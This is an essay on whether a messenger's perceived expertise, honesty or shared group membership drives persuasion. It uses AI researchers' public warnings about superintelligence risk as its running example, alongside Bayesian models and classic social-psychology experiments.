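# Telling shared identity apart from expertise in the credibility of messengers

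## Why a messenger's knowledge and group membership are hard to tell apart

How many people a warning persuades can depend on who gives it. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1930s, and most of their explanations depend on whether the audience believes that the messenger knows the subject, is honest, or belongs to the same group as they do. These explanations are unusually hard to separate for warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), because the people giving the warnings are often AI researchers, as are many of the people they most want to convince.

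In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, his most widely shared line was "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

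Before weighing any argument, a reader of the post learns that Coxon knows how companies build large models, belongs to the field, and has heard things outsiders have not. He wrote that senior people who choose sensible phrases for the press confess their fear in private. The reader can also guess at his motives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had given up one financial reason to exaggerate the power of the company's technology. He still held equity in OpenAI. Hubinger was more open to suspicion of a financial motive because he still worked for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took his reply for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing because it came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion.

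Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, far more than earlier insiders who had said much the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. All three people had both the knowledge and the group membership, so neither explains much of the gap in reach. Lichtenberg attributes it to timing, since American opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and to cascades, in which people take up a claim because they see that others have. Views also measure exposure rather than changes of mind.

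### The terms

The *messenger effect* is the difference in how persuasive a message is when researchers attribute it to different sources. The text has to stay the same because an expert writing their own message would probably also write a better one.

*Competence* is how much the audience thinks the messenger knows about the specific matter being discussed. Coxon's work on pretraining is directly relevant to how fast models improve, but less obviously relevant to whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which is closer to Hubinger's job. *Trustworthiness* is how honest and well-meaning the audience thinks the messenger is. *Credibility* is competence and trustworthiness combined.

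*Shared identity* means that the audience sees the messenger as a fellow member of a group. That group is the audience's *in-group*, and a group the audience does not consider itself part of is an *out-group*. An *ML insider* is someone who does machine-learning research or has built AI systems.

The everyday word "insider" blurs access to information with shared identity. Coxon claimed that AI may kill everyone and that the people who build it believe this. He knows what they believe through his membership of the labs. A reader who has never written code can accept his testimony about these people because he had direct access to them, without feeling any kinship with him. Such access adds to a messenger's competence, but it does not by itself create shared identity, which is a relation between messenger and reader.

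### Why trustworthiness is the difficult term

In *Processes of Opinion Change*, Kelman (1961) adopted a distinction about credibility from the psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley. An audience may believe a messenger because he is likely to know the truth or because he is likely to tell it. Kelman suggested that the second quality, trustworthiness, may depend on overall respect, lack of vested interest, and like-mindedness.

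Coxon's lost equity is evidence of a lack of vested interest, which has nothing to do with groups. Like-mindedness does involve them, because people often infer good intentions from shared membership. A machine-learning researcher may reason that a colleague with the same training, and a reputation to lose among the same people, would not mislead her about a result. His membership makes her trust him more, which makes his warning more persuasive.

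When shared membership makes a messenger seem more trustworthy, an analyst can count the gain under credibility, because trustworthiness is by definition half of credibility, or under identity, because membership produced it. Neither choice is a mistake, but two analysts who choose differently can look at the same data and disagree about whether identity matters.

### Two identity effects

Defining two quantities avoids the dispute over whether persuasion gained through trust counts as part of the effect of shared identity. The *identity effect net of competence* is what shared identity adds to persuasion when perceived competence is held fixed but perceived trustworthiness can vary, so it includes any persuasion gained because membership makes the messenger seem more honest. The *identity effect net of credibility* is what shared identity adds when both are held fixed, which excludes that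 gain.

A simple linear model makes the difference exact. Let C be perceived competence, T trustworthiness, and M shared identity (1 if the audience sees the messenger as a member, 0 if not). Suppose that

persuasion = a + b·C + d·T + e·M

and that trustworthiness itself depends on the other two:

T = f + h·C + g·M.

The identity effect is then e net of credibility and e + d·g net of competence, where d·g is the part that runs through trust. If membership makes a messenger seem more honest and honesty persuades, the effect net of competence is larger. It can be large even when e is zero, and three views of how membership and competence are related differ on this point.

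The table applies the model to an audience of machine-learning researchers, using invented figures. Each figure is the number of points by which a messenger moves the average reader. The calculations use b = 5, d = 0.5, e = 1, g = 6 and h = 2, with competence scored as 0 or 1 and a starting value of 2 points for a messenger with neither attribute.

| | Audience sees a member of its field | Audience sees a non-member |
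|---|---|---|
| **Competent on the matter** | ML researcher who has studied the risk: 12 | Risk analyst who has studied AI closely but never worked in the field: 8 |
| **Not competent on the matter** | ML researcher whose own work lies far from the question: 6 | Lay person: 2 |

The natural comparison, and the cheapest to run, is between the ML researcher who has studied the risk and the lay person. These two messengers are on the diagonal of the table, so they differ in both competence and membership, and the gap between them is 10 points. In this invented case, competence supplies 6 of the points and membership 4, but a study with only those two messengers would find the same 10 points if competence supplied all of them or none.

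Including the risk analyst and the unqualified colleague makes it possible to separate the effect of identity from that of competence. Comparing the ML researcher who has studied the risk with the equally competent risk analyst gives an identity effect of 4 points, net of competence. Comparing all four messengers still can't show that 3 of those points came through trust and 1 by another path, so a study must also account for trustworthiness to find this out. The calculation also assumes that the effects of identity and competence add up. If membership counts for more when the messenger is competent, the identity effect is larger for experts than for everyone else.

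### Where the distinction comes from

The classic experiment on source credibility did not separate a messenger's knowledge from group membership. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), Yale students read four articles, each with the name of its supposed source at the end. Some read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text attributed to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, so the sources differed in both expertise and nationality. Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for sources the experimenters had chosen as highly credible and 6.6% for those chosen as less credible. The students learned the facts about equally well from both. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had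 vanished, because agreement with the high-credibility sources had fallen and agreement with the low-credibility ones had risen.

Hovland and Weiss used the word "credibility" in their title but asked the students only about trustworthiness. About 94% called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% said the same of Pravda, but the students weren't asked which knew more about submarines. To an American student in 1951, the two were also on opposite sides of the Cold War. The gap in persuasion was wider on this topic than on the other three, at 36.0% against zero. On the future of cinemas, the sources were Fortune magazine and a film-gossip columnist. Both were American and differed more clearly in business knowledge than in allegiance, and the columnist was slightly more persuasive. This pattern could reflect group membership, but it is weak evidence because each figure rests on only 25 to 36 cases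 and the topics differed in other ways. Hovland and Weiss also had no neutral source, as they admitted in a footnote, so they could not say whether Oppenheimer's name had raised agreement or Pravda's had lowered it.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, separated kinds of influence by the reason a person accepts it. In *identification* a person takes on a view to establish or maintain a relationship, with another person or a group, that forms part of who she thinks she is. In *internalization* she takes it on because its content fits her own values, and here the messenger's credibility is what counts. (*Compliance* is going along to win a reward or approval.)

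Kelman expected these kinds of agreement to produce opinions that behave differently. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes his test. Black college freshmen each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One interviewee had power over things the students wanted; one was attractive, meaning that a continued relationship with him would be desirable; one was credible; and one was low on all three. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one when the speaker was prominent in their minds and could see their answers, one when he was prominent but could not see them, and one when neither was true. Opinions that came from the powerful speaker appeared only when he could see the answers, those from the attractive speaker only when he was prominent, and those from the credible speaker in all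 three questionnaires.

If this carries over, an ML researcher who accepts a colleague's warning through identification should express the view mainly when she is thinking of herself as a member of the field, while one who has internalized it should express it whenever the relevant values come up. The process therefore matters even if both researchers give the same answer when first asked.

In Kelman's scheme, shared group membership can work through either identification or internalization. Kelman later noted that identification readily matches social identity theory, which describes how people define themselves through groups. But like-mindedness also makes a messenger seem more trustworthy and therefore more credible, and credibility leads to internalization. Kelman warned that the processes seldom occur in pure form.

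French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, made a related distinction when they sorted social power into types to compare the changes each produces. *Expert power* rests on the belief that the other person has special knowledge, while *referent power* rests on identification with that person. A respected ML researcher who warns other ML researchers has both kinds of power.

### Membership depends on the audience

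Coxon is a colleague to machine-learning researchers, but to most of the people who saw his post he is a competent outsider, a specialist from another industry. Axios remarked that researchers' talk of probabilities sounds foreign to most people: inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. The commentator Newport even treated the insiders' statements as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

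Changing the audience therefore changes what a comparison between messengers measures. Suppose that members of the general public read the same warning from either an ML insider or an ordinary citizen. The insider has more competence, but the citizen shares the readers' identity. If the invented figures above held for this audience too, the insider would move readers by 8 points and the citizen by 6. The insider's lead would be 2 points, compared with 10 among researchers, even though competence and membership each had the same effect as before. The difference between messengers can therefore understate the effect of expertise in a public sample and overstate it among researchers.

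Readers in the same profession can disagree about whether a messenger belongs to their group. A university researcher might see an Anthropic employee as a fellow scientist or as someone loyal to the company. Coxon wrote of companies "gambling with our lives", which grouped him with his readers as people at risk, while Hubinger used "we" to mean the people building the technology. Some readers will have seen Coxon as one of them and others will have still seen him as an AI researcher, so researchers have to ask readers how they saw him.

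## The view that shared membership persuades as evidence of reliability

A machine-learning researcher who reads that AI could kill everyone within a decade can check some of the reasoning, such as how quickly models have improved, but no experiment she could run would settle the rest. So she has to decide how much to rely on the person warning her.

On one view, shared membership helps a listener judge whether a messenger is reliable. She can't directly observe what he knows or whether he has a reason to mislead her, but membership is evidence about both. A colleague's training and reputation count in his favour, and so does their shared interest, since a policy that hurt her career would probably hurt his too. None of this requires her to feel loyal to him. If she learned the same things about a stranger, by reading his work and finding out who paid him, she ought to believe the stranger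 just as much.

On this view the identity effect net of credibility should be zero, and any identity effect net of competence should come entirely through trust.

### Knowledge and common interests

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins developed a version of this view in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book about how people who know little about politics can still make reasoned choices. In their model, as Lupia (2004) summarises it, a voter must choose between two options, and a speaker tells her whether one is better or worse than the other. The speaker can lie, and the voter is unsure what he knows and what he wants. Unless some outside force intervenes, he can persuade her only if she believes both that he is knowledgeable and that they have interests in common.

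Lupia lists three outside forces that can substitute for these beliefs: verification, penalties for lying, and visible effort that requires a sacrifice from the speaker. A speaker who would be punished heavily for lying has a reason to tell the truth even to people whose interests he does not share. Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic two months before his equity vested is close to the third. A reader with no tie to Coxon can take it as a sign that he means what he says, so she has less need of a shared profession as evidence of his sincerity.

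Members of the same group can have different interests. Researchers at two rival AI companies belong to the same field, but they may disagree about a regulation that would burden only one of the companies. If the researcher at the burdened company reasoned as Lupia and McCubbins describe, she would discount the other researcher's opinion of the regulation and listen to a knowledgeable outsider who stood to lose from it in the same way she did. Shared membership should therefore matter less to her as she learns more about what a messenger wants.

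### How far an alarm should move a reader

These conditions don't settle how much a reader should change her mind when she is only fairly sure of the speaker. She can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief, by multiplying the odds she gave the claim beforehand by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

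Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, applied the theorem to a model with three yes-or-no variables: whether the claim is true, whether the source is reliable, and whether the source reports evidence for the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had explored the same kind of model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The reader doesn't know whether the source is reliable, so she averages over the two possibilities:

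P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

She then does the same for the case in which the claim is false.

A simple version for warnings needs two assumptions about how messengers behave. A reliable messenger raises the alarm if the danger is real and stays quiet if it is not. An unreliable messenger raises the alarm with probability a, whatever the truth. If the reader thinks that the messenger is reliable with probability r, an alarm has the likelihood ratio

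[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a].

The probability that a messenger is reliable, r, depends on his competence and trustworthiness. Let c be the probability that he knows the answer, and t the probability that he would report it honestly. If the two are independent, r = c × t.

Suppose the reader is at first 10% sure that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a = 0.5. She rates the messenger's competence at c = 0.9 and his trustworthiness at t = 0.8, so r = 0.72. He would raise the alarm with probability 0.86 if the danger were real and 0.14 if it were not, a ratio of about 6.1. Multiplying her odds by 6.1 gives 0.68 to 1, or a belief of 41%. The table shows her resulting belief if she halves her estimate of his competence, his trustworthiness, or both.

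| Competence (c) | Trustworthiness (t) | Reliability (r) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 6.14 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 2.13 | 19% |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.13 | 19% |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 14% |

A reader who doubts the messenger's honesty and a reader who doubts his knowledge both finish at 19%, so nobody could tell from their final beliefs which doubt each reader had. If outsiders persuade machine-learning researchers less than insiders do, the gap could be the same size whether the researchers think outsiders are ignorant or think they are knowledgeable but less candid.

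The effect of trust also depends on competence. Suppose that membership works purely as evidence of honesty and raises t from 0.4 to 0.8. The reader's belief then rises from 19% to 41% if the messenger is highly competent, but only from 14% to 19% if he is not. This interaction is not an artifact of measuring belief in percentages, since the likelihood ratio also grows more for the competent messenger (by a factor of 2.9, against 1.5). The model produces the interaction because it multiplies c by t, so an experimenter who finds that membership helps experts more than novices cannot conclude from that alone that identity adds something beyond evidence.

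The reader should revise her opinion of the messenger as well as of the danger. In the top row of the table, she was 72% sure that he was reliable before he spoke. Once he has raised an alarm that she thought had one chance in ten of being true, she should be only 34% sure. If she had thought the danger as likely as not, her opinion of him would have stayed the same. In the experiments described in *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content*, people spontaneously revised their beliefs about a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. So when researchers ask about a messenger's credibility after showing his warning, the answers are partly a reaction to the warning, and a low rating may be a result of his failure to persuade as well as a cause of it.

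### Whether people weigh sources this way

The model describes how a reader ought to reason, but actual readers may reason differently. Hahn and colleagues tested one implication, that the source and the content of an argument should interact. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, one person argues that a drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. There was either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about them either in the journal Science or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. The better source and the stronger evidence each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than expected from their separate effects.

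In a further experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed an energy drink would increase their energy, before and after an argument from either an independent consumer watchdog or a junk email. The watchdog was clearly more persuasive only when the argument was of middling quality, relying on praise from athletes. When the argument cited laboratory tests, the junk email was about as persuasive. Hahn and colleagues also count this result as support for their account, but it supports the account less than it appears to, because several quite different results would have fitted. The account allows a better source to make stronger evidence matter either more or less, depending on how convinced people already are.

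Neither experiment separates competence from trustworthiness, since Science is both better informed and more honest than a junk mailer. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) uses a Bayesian network that represents an expert's competence and trustworthiness separately. In two experiments, people's ratings of claims backed by an expert were broadly consistent with the network's predictions.

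### Varying competence and trustworthiness in corrections

Research on corrections offers a more direct test. People often keep relying on a false report after someone retracts it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. By varying who makes the retraction, researchers can see what kind of person is able to reduce that reliance. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025) argue in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* that it is rational to keep relying on a retracted report when the person retracting it is less credible than the original source.

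*Testing the role of source credibility on memory for inferences* (Guillory, 2012) reports three experiments on political information, and a 2013 article by Guillory and Lisa Geraci has the same three-part design. In the article, participants read that someone had seen a politician take a bribe, and then read a correction. They relied less on the bribery story when the correction came from someone high in both expertise and trustworthiness. Greater trustworthiness alone also reduced their reliance, but greater expertise alone made no significant difference. The successful manipulations had an average partial eta-squared of 0.145, which is large by the usual conventions. This measure is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation associated with the source.

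Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, were dissatisfied with how the article had varied expertise. Its high-expertise sources included the accused politician and his campaign manager, who understood politics but had an obvious motive to deny the bribe. This kind of expertise was closer to involvement in the events than to training or skill.

Ecker and Antonio therefore crossed expertise and trustworthiness in a factorial design. Fifty-three Australian undergraduates each read several news stories, such as one in which pollution from a mining company seemed to have killed fish in a river. A named person then denied the claim, and his role gave him high or low expertise and high or low trustworthiness. Ecker and Antonio had chosen the roles using ratings from a separate sample. They scored how much each student's later reasoning relied on the original claim, from 0 to 10, with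 lower scores meaning a more effective correction.

When an untrustworthy source corrected the story, students' average score was 5.04 if the source had low expertise and 5.19 if it had high expertise, close to the 5.31 average without a correction. Corrections from trustworthy sources lowered the average to 4.37 and 4.33, respectively. Trustworthiness had a significant effect but expertise did not, and the two did not interact.

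This result fits the simple model poorly. As the model predicts, honesty mattered even though the questions were factual. But if reliability is competence multiplied by trustworthiness, expertise should have helped at least the trustworthy sources. A weak manipulation doesn't explain why it failed to help, because the students rated the high- and low-expertise sources about 1.1 points apart on a 0-to-4 scale, slightly more than the 0.9 points between the trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. The students also didn't report believing the trustworthy sources' retractions significantly more, although trust is supposed to work through belief.

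The effect of trustworthiness is also uncertain. Ecker and Antonio ran another experiment with 68 students in which every source was an expert and only trustworthiness varied. Scores were 5.88 after a correction from an untrustworthy source and 5.24 after one from a trustworthy source, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both were higher than the 4.93 students gave when nobody corrected the story. The students rated the credibility of each message as they read it, and Ecker and Antonio suspect that this made them sceptical of corrections in general, though they acknowledge that the explanation is speculative. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that trustworthy sources were no more effective than expert ones.

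Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, offered a reason why expertise had seemed not to matter. Many of the experts in earlier studies had a vested interest in the retraction, which may have led readers to wonder whether the expert was lying and overlook what he knew. They gave 226 online workers a story about a warehouse fire for which a paper company might be liable because of carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. A police investigator then said there was no evidence of such materials. The investigator had either 20 years' experience and hundreds of fire investigations, or less than a year's experience and no earlier cases. In half the versions, he also owned a significant amount of the company's stock.

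When the investigator had no stake, experience raised belief in his retraction by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, even after Susmann and Wegener adjusted for how trustworthy people found him. When he owned stock, experience slightly lowered belief. In a follow-up with 353 students, they also told some readers that he was a man of integrity and others that he was rumoured to lie. Experience raised belief by about 0.7 points when he had no vested interest and had almost no effect when he did.

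This is much closer to the multiplication in the model. Doubling competence in the table takes the reader from 19% to 41% if she trusts the messenger, but only from 14% to 19% if she does not. A messenger's knowledge is of little use to her if he may use it to deceive her. Vested interests explain the null result for expertise well in the bribery experiments, where the experts included the accused man, but less well in Ecker and Antonio's first experiment, where expertise made no difference even among sources the students trusted. Part of the discrepancy may come from what the researchers measured. Ecker and Antonio's main score came from the inferences people drew about the story, and Susmann and Wegener suspected that expertise affects belief more than it affects such inferences. Among their online workers, experience without a vested interest clearly reduced belief in the false claim,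 but its effect on inferences was not significant.

### Whether membership should matter on questions of fact

Someone could accept that shared membership is good evidence on questions of value but deny that it should count at all on questions of fact. Whether a policy is good for a reader depends partly on what she wants, so a person who shares her values can advise her better. But nobody's values affect whether a mine polluted a river. Once she knows that the messenger is competent to judge that, his membership in her group seems irrelevant, and giving it weight looks like prejudice.

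The reply is that people can have different incentives to report a fact even if it is the same for everyone. A reader who can't see whether the mine polluted the river has to take somebody's word for it, and a mine employee may know the answer better than anyone while having the most to lose from admitting it. The correction experiments all concerned such facts, and a source's financial stake changed what people believed about the cause of a fire. In a 2010 study described by Ecker and Antonio, Guillory and Geraci asked people why they thought someone had issued a correction. Most thought it fixed a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up and were more likely to keep relying on the original claim.

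The objection is still right about some factual questions. If the reader can easily check the answer, or if no one would gain from lying about it, she learns nothing useful about a competent messenger from shared membership. The effect of shared identity, after accounting for competence, should then shrink towards zero. If it didn't, that would count against the view that membership persuades only as evidence, at least as an account of careful reasoning. This is hard to test with warnings about superintelligence, because nobody can yet check them and many of the people who make or dispute them have money or careers at stake.

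The kind of lie the reader suspects also matters. The simple model leaves this out because it uses the same a for messengers who don't know the truth and messengers who would conceal it. Suppose instead that an honest but ignorant messenger raises the alarm half the time, while a dishonest one raises it with probability d. The probability of an alarm is then 0.5t(1 − c) + (1 − t)d when there is no danger, and higher by c × t when there is.

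If dishonest messengers profit from fear, d might be 0.9. A competent messenger whom the reader distrusts (c = 0.9, t = 0.4) then raises her belief from 10% to 15%, and a less competent one whom she trusts (c = 0.45, t = 0.8) raises it to 17%. If dishonest messengers prefer to keep people calm, d might be 0.1, and the same two messengers raise her belief to 38% and 22%. So a competence gap and a trust gap have the same effect on her belief only when ignorance and dishonesty produce false alarms equally often. When the suspected motive is to spread fear, the effects still differ so little that an experiment would need a very large sample to tell them apart.

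How much an employee's membership of the AI industry counts as evidence depends on what the reader thinks the industry wants her to believe. If she thinks AI companies play down their risks, an employee's warning should impress her even if she doesn't trust him in general, because someone who wanted to hide the danger would hardly raise a false alarm. If she thinks the companies stir up fear for profit, as many did when Evan Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning weeks before a share offering, she should discount the same warning from the same employee.

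None of these experiments on corrections varied whether the messenger belonged to the reader's own group. They provide evidence on whether perceived honesty matters, but not on whether readers infer honesty from membership or whether that inference is sensible. A researcher might trust her colleagues because she knows how much they would lose by deceiving her, or because people tend to think well of their own side. Statistical analyses of whether membership persuades by raising perceived credibility can't distinguish these explanations, because it would do so in both cases. An experimenter could learn more by giving her good independent evidence of the messenger's motives. If she infers honesty from membership, that evidence should make membership matter less, whereas a habit of favouring her own side could persist despite it.

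## The view that shared membership persuades whatever the messenger knows

A rival view is that people accept claims from a fellow member that they would reject from an equally informed outsider, because they want to belong to the group or protect it. A machine-learning researcher who favours her own side may therefore not be estimating anyone's honesty.

The case for this view begins with the observation that one researcher's opinion will barely affect whether AI turns out to be dangerous, but may well affect how her colleagues treat her. If a respected colleague warns that AI could kill everyone, she can agree and stay on good terms with the people she works with. If an outsider gives the same warning, agreeing means siding with a stranger against her own profession, even if she learns that the outsider is expert and honest. She might therefore think the two messengers equally credible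 but change her mind only when her colleague gives the warning. The identity effect net of credibility, e in the linear model, would then be greater than zero.

The two motives apply to different messages. A wish to belong should make her agree with any view her colleagues hold as a group, including that AI is safe. A wish to protect the group should matter only when a message makes the group look bad.

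### Conforming to others and learning from them

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave the standard description of the wish to belong. *Informational influence* leads a person to accept what someone else says as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* leads her to conform to someone else's expectations when meeting them brings solidarity and failing to meet them brings alienation. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People sometimes say things they don't believe in order to agree with others, and they sometimes learn from an opponent they don't want to please.

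To study normative influence, Deutsch and Gerard adapted Solomon Asch's line-matching task. They asked 101 New York University students to judge which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on two-thirds of the trials three other people all gave the same wrong answer. In the most relevant comparison, each student sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed the answers of the three others, who did not exist. Thirteen students did this as individuals. Deutsch and Gerard told another 15 that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets.

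Over the 24 trials with a wrong majority, the individuals followed it 5.9 times on average and the group members 12.5 times. Seven of the 15 group members mentioned, without prompting, feeling an obligation to the others, while none of the individuals did. The individuals still made more errors than Asch's participants, who averaged less than one when they judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of this error to informational influence, since three people who agree are normally worth listening to.

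They attributed the extra errors in the groups to normative influence, but this is less certain. They accepted that group members usually trust one another's judgments more, because they have found each other reliable and are confident of each other's goodwill, and that this trust strengthens informational influence too. They argued that such trust could not explain their result because the students were strangers who all evidently wanted to answer correctly. But the tickets gave the supposed group members a new reason to be careful, so a student could sensibly have given their answers more weight. The experiment also had no out-group. It compared people in a group with people in no group, which is different from comparing a colleague's warning with an outsider's.

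Its other conditions indicate when normative influence is likely to be strong. Without the group prize, students who answered aloud, face to face with three of the experimenters' accomplices, followed the majority 7.1 times, compared with 5.9 behind the partitions. When students behind the partitions first wrote down their own judgment on a signed sheet for the experimenter, the figure fell to 1.4. A researcher might therefore endorse a colleague's warning at a lab meeting but not in an anonymous survey. Recording her opinion before she reads the warning could also make her less willing to change it.

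### A group based on taste in paintings

A cleaner test would change only the messenger's group and leave people's incentives alone. In *Group Membership and Social Influence*, Barnum and Markovsky (2007) asked whether membership alone can give a person influence. They had 98 male students choose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. They then told one set of men that both they and their future partner preferred Klee, and a second set that they preferred Klee but their partner preferred Kandinsky. A third set heard nothing about their own or their partner's taste. The partner was in fact a computer program.

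The men judged which of two colours covered more of a rectangle, in 25 rectangles designed to be too ambiguous for anyone to be good at the task. Each man gave an answer, saw his partner's answer, which usually differed, and then gave a final one. When the two disagreed, men paired with a fellow Klee admirer changed to the partner's answer 44% of the time. Men paired with a Kandinsky admirer did so 37% of the time, as did men who knew nothing about their partner's taste. Group membership therefore seems to have increased the in-group partner's influence without reducing the out-group partner's. Hovland and Weiss could not tell these two effects apart.

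The evidence is thin, because Barnum and Markovsky analysed only 65 of the 98 men and the difference between in-group and out-group partners was barely significant (p = 0.045). They excluded 23 men for reporting that they cared little about correct answers or paid little attention to their partner. This is questionable, because they expected membership to affect attention to the partner. However, the three conditions lost similar numbers of men, and a statistical correction for the exclusions made only a modest difference.

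A larger problem is that the men could infer their partner's ability from shared taste. Barnum and Markovsky had told them that the experiment was about how artistic preference relates to decision making, so a man might well suppose that someone who shared his taste had a similar ability to compare areas, even though a liking for Klee is little evidence of that skill. Afterwards the men rated an in-group partner's ability at 55 out of 100 and an out-group partner's at 46, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test. Barnum and Markovsky had predicted this difference because, in their theory, uncertain people expect fellow members to be more able and defer to them for that reason.

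So a trivial label changed how much influence a partner had, but it may have done so by changing how able he seemed. The men had little reason to doubt the partner's honesty, since he was apparently working on the same task, and Barnum and Markovsky did not ask about it.

### Australian and foreign critics of Australia

If people infer ability from a label as slight as a taste for Klee, an experimenter has to vary the messenger's knowledge directly. Hornsey and Imani (2004) did this in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, using criticism of a group, where the wish to protect the group should be strongest. People tend to respond less defensively when the same criticism of their group comes from a member than from an outsider, which psychologists call the *intergroup sensitivity effect*. Hornsey and Imani wanted to know whether the effect comes from concern for the group or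 from a belief that outsiders lack experience of it.

The University of Queensland paper *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) reports three experiments on how Australians respond to criticism of Australia. Participants read a transcript of an interview in which the speaker said that Australians were racist towards Aborigines, intolerant of Asians and uncultured. Only 5% strongly disagreed when the speaker was Australian, compared with half when he was English. Participants also liked the English speaker less and felt more negative emotion about what he had said.

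In the first two experiments, Hornsey and Imani varied how much experience the foreign critic had of Australia, and it made no difference. Hornsey told the university that foreigners who had lived and worked in the country for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. Participants' ratings of how constructive the speaker meant to be accounted statistically for the gap between Australian and foreign critics, but their ratings of his experience did not. In the third experiment, experience did not help foreign critics, but a lack of it could hurt Australian ones.

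In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019) adapted Hornsey and Imani's rating scales for 153 students in Germany, who read a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant. On a seven-point scale, students rated the motives behind the comment at 3.9 if the commenter was European and 2.5 if he was American, a gap of 1.38 standard deviations. They also found the American's comment more threatening, by 0.56 standard deviations. In their written replies they agreed with the American less, but by only 0.41 standard deviations. In two similar experiments with 241 students at the University of Wyoming, agreement did not differ significantly between in-group and out-group critics. The messenger effect concerns whether people accept a point, and the critic's group affected that much less than it affected what students thought of his motives.

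If Hornsey and Imani's result holds for warnings about AI, a risk analyst who spends years studying machine learning will be no more persuasive to its practitioners as a result. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) suggest in *Shooting the messenger* that better arguments would not help her either, since people in their research rejected outside critics however good their arguments were. Both findings apply only if researchers hear the warning as criticism. Jacob Coxon's post was plainly an accusation, but a forecast of how fast models will improve does not have to be one.

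How people respond to criticism also depends on what is criticised. *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2021) compared criticism of people's competence with criticism of their morals. People thought better of critics who targeted their competence, and more often said they had changed their behaviour after such criticism, whether or not the critic belonged to their group. A researcher may therefore resist being called reckless, even by a colleague, more than being told that her safety method will fail.

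### Whether constructive intent is part of credibility

Hornsey and Imani's experiments are good evidence that outsiders do not lose influence merely because they seem ignorant. They are much weaker evidence that membership persuades independently of credibility, because judging a critic's intent to be constructive is part of judging him trustworthy, which means well-meaning as well as honest. Rösler and colleagues class perceived intentions, trust and credibility together as judgments about the critic. Hornsey and Imani found that identity had an effect after accounting for competence, but much of that effect may depend on trust, so there could be none left after accounting for credibility. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups* (2023) reports the same pattern in two studies in the United States, in which the perceived legitimacy and constructiveness of a comment again accounted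 for the effect.

Someone who thinks that membership is evidence of motive can accept all of this, including the asymmetry in the third experiment. If reliability is competence multiplied by trustworthiness, a difference in knowledge affects the credibility of an Australian whom people trust much more than that of a foreigner whom they distrust.

A defender of the view that people protect their group could reply that wishing a group well is different from being honest. An Englishman who dislikes Australians may sincerely believe that they are racist, and he may be right. His dislike is a reason to suspect that he chose his examples unfairly, but not that he is lying. When participants call his comments unconstructive, they may mean that he is not on their side, which is close to saying again that he is an outsider. If researchers count that judgment as trustworthiness, they make the effect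 of loyalty part of credibility by definition. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to ask participants separately whether the critic believes what he says and whether he wishes the group well.

Thürmer and colleagues have evidence that suspicion of outsiders serves the group. In their first experiment, 118 Wyoming students had five minutes to reply to a comment about the lack of culture and diversity at their university and to solve as many anagrams as they could. The comment supposedly came from a fellow student or a student at a rival university in Colorado. Those who thought it came from the rival university spent 129 seconds on their reply and solved 3.7 anagrams, while the others spent 90 seconds and solved 5.2.

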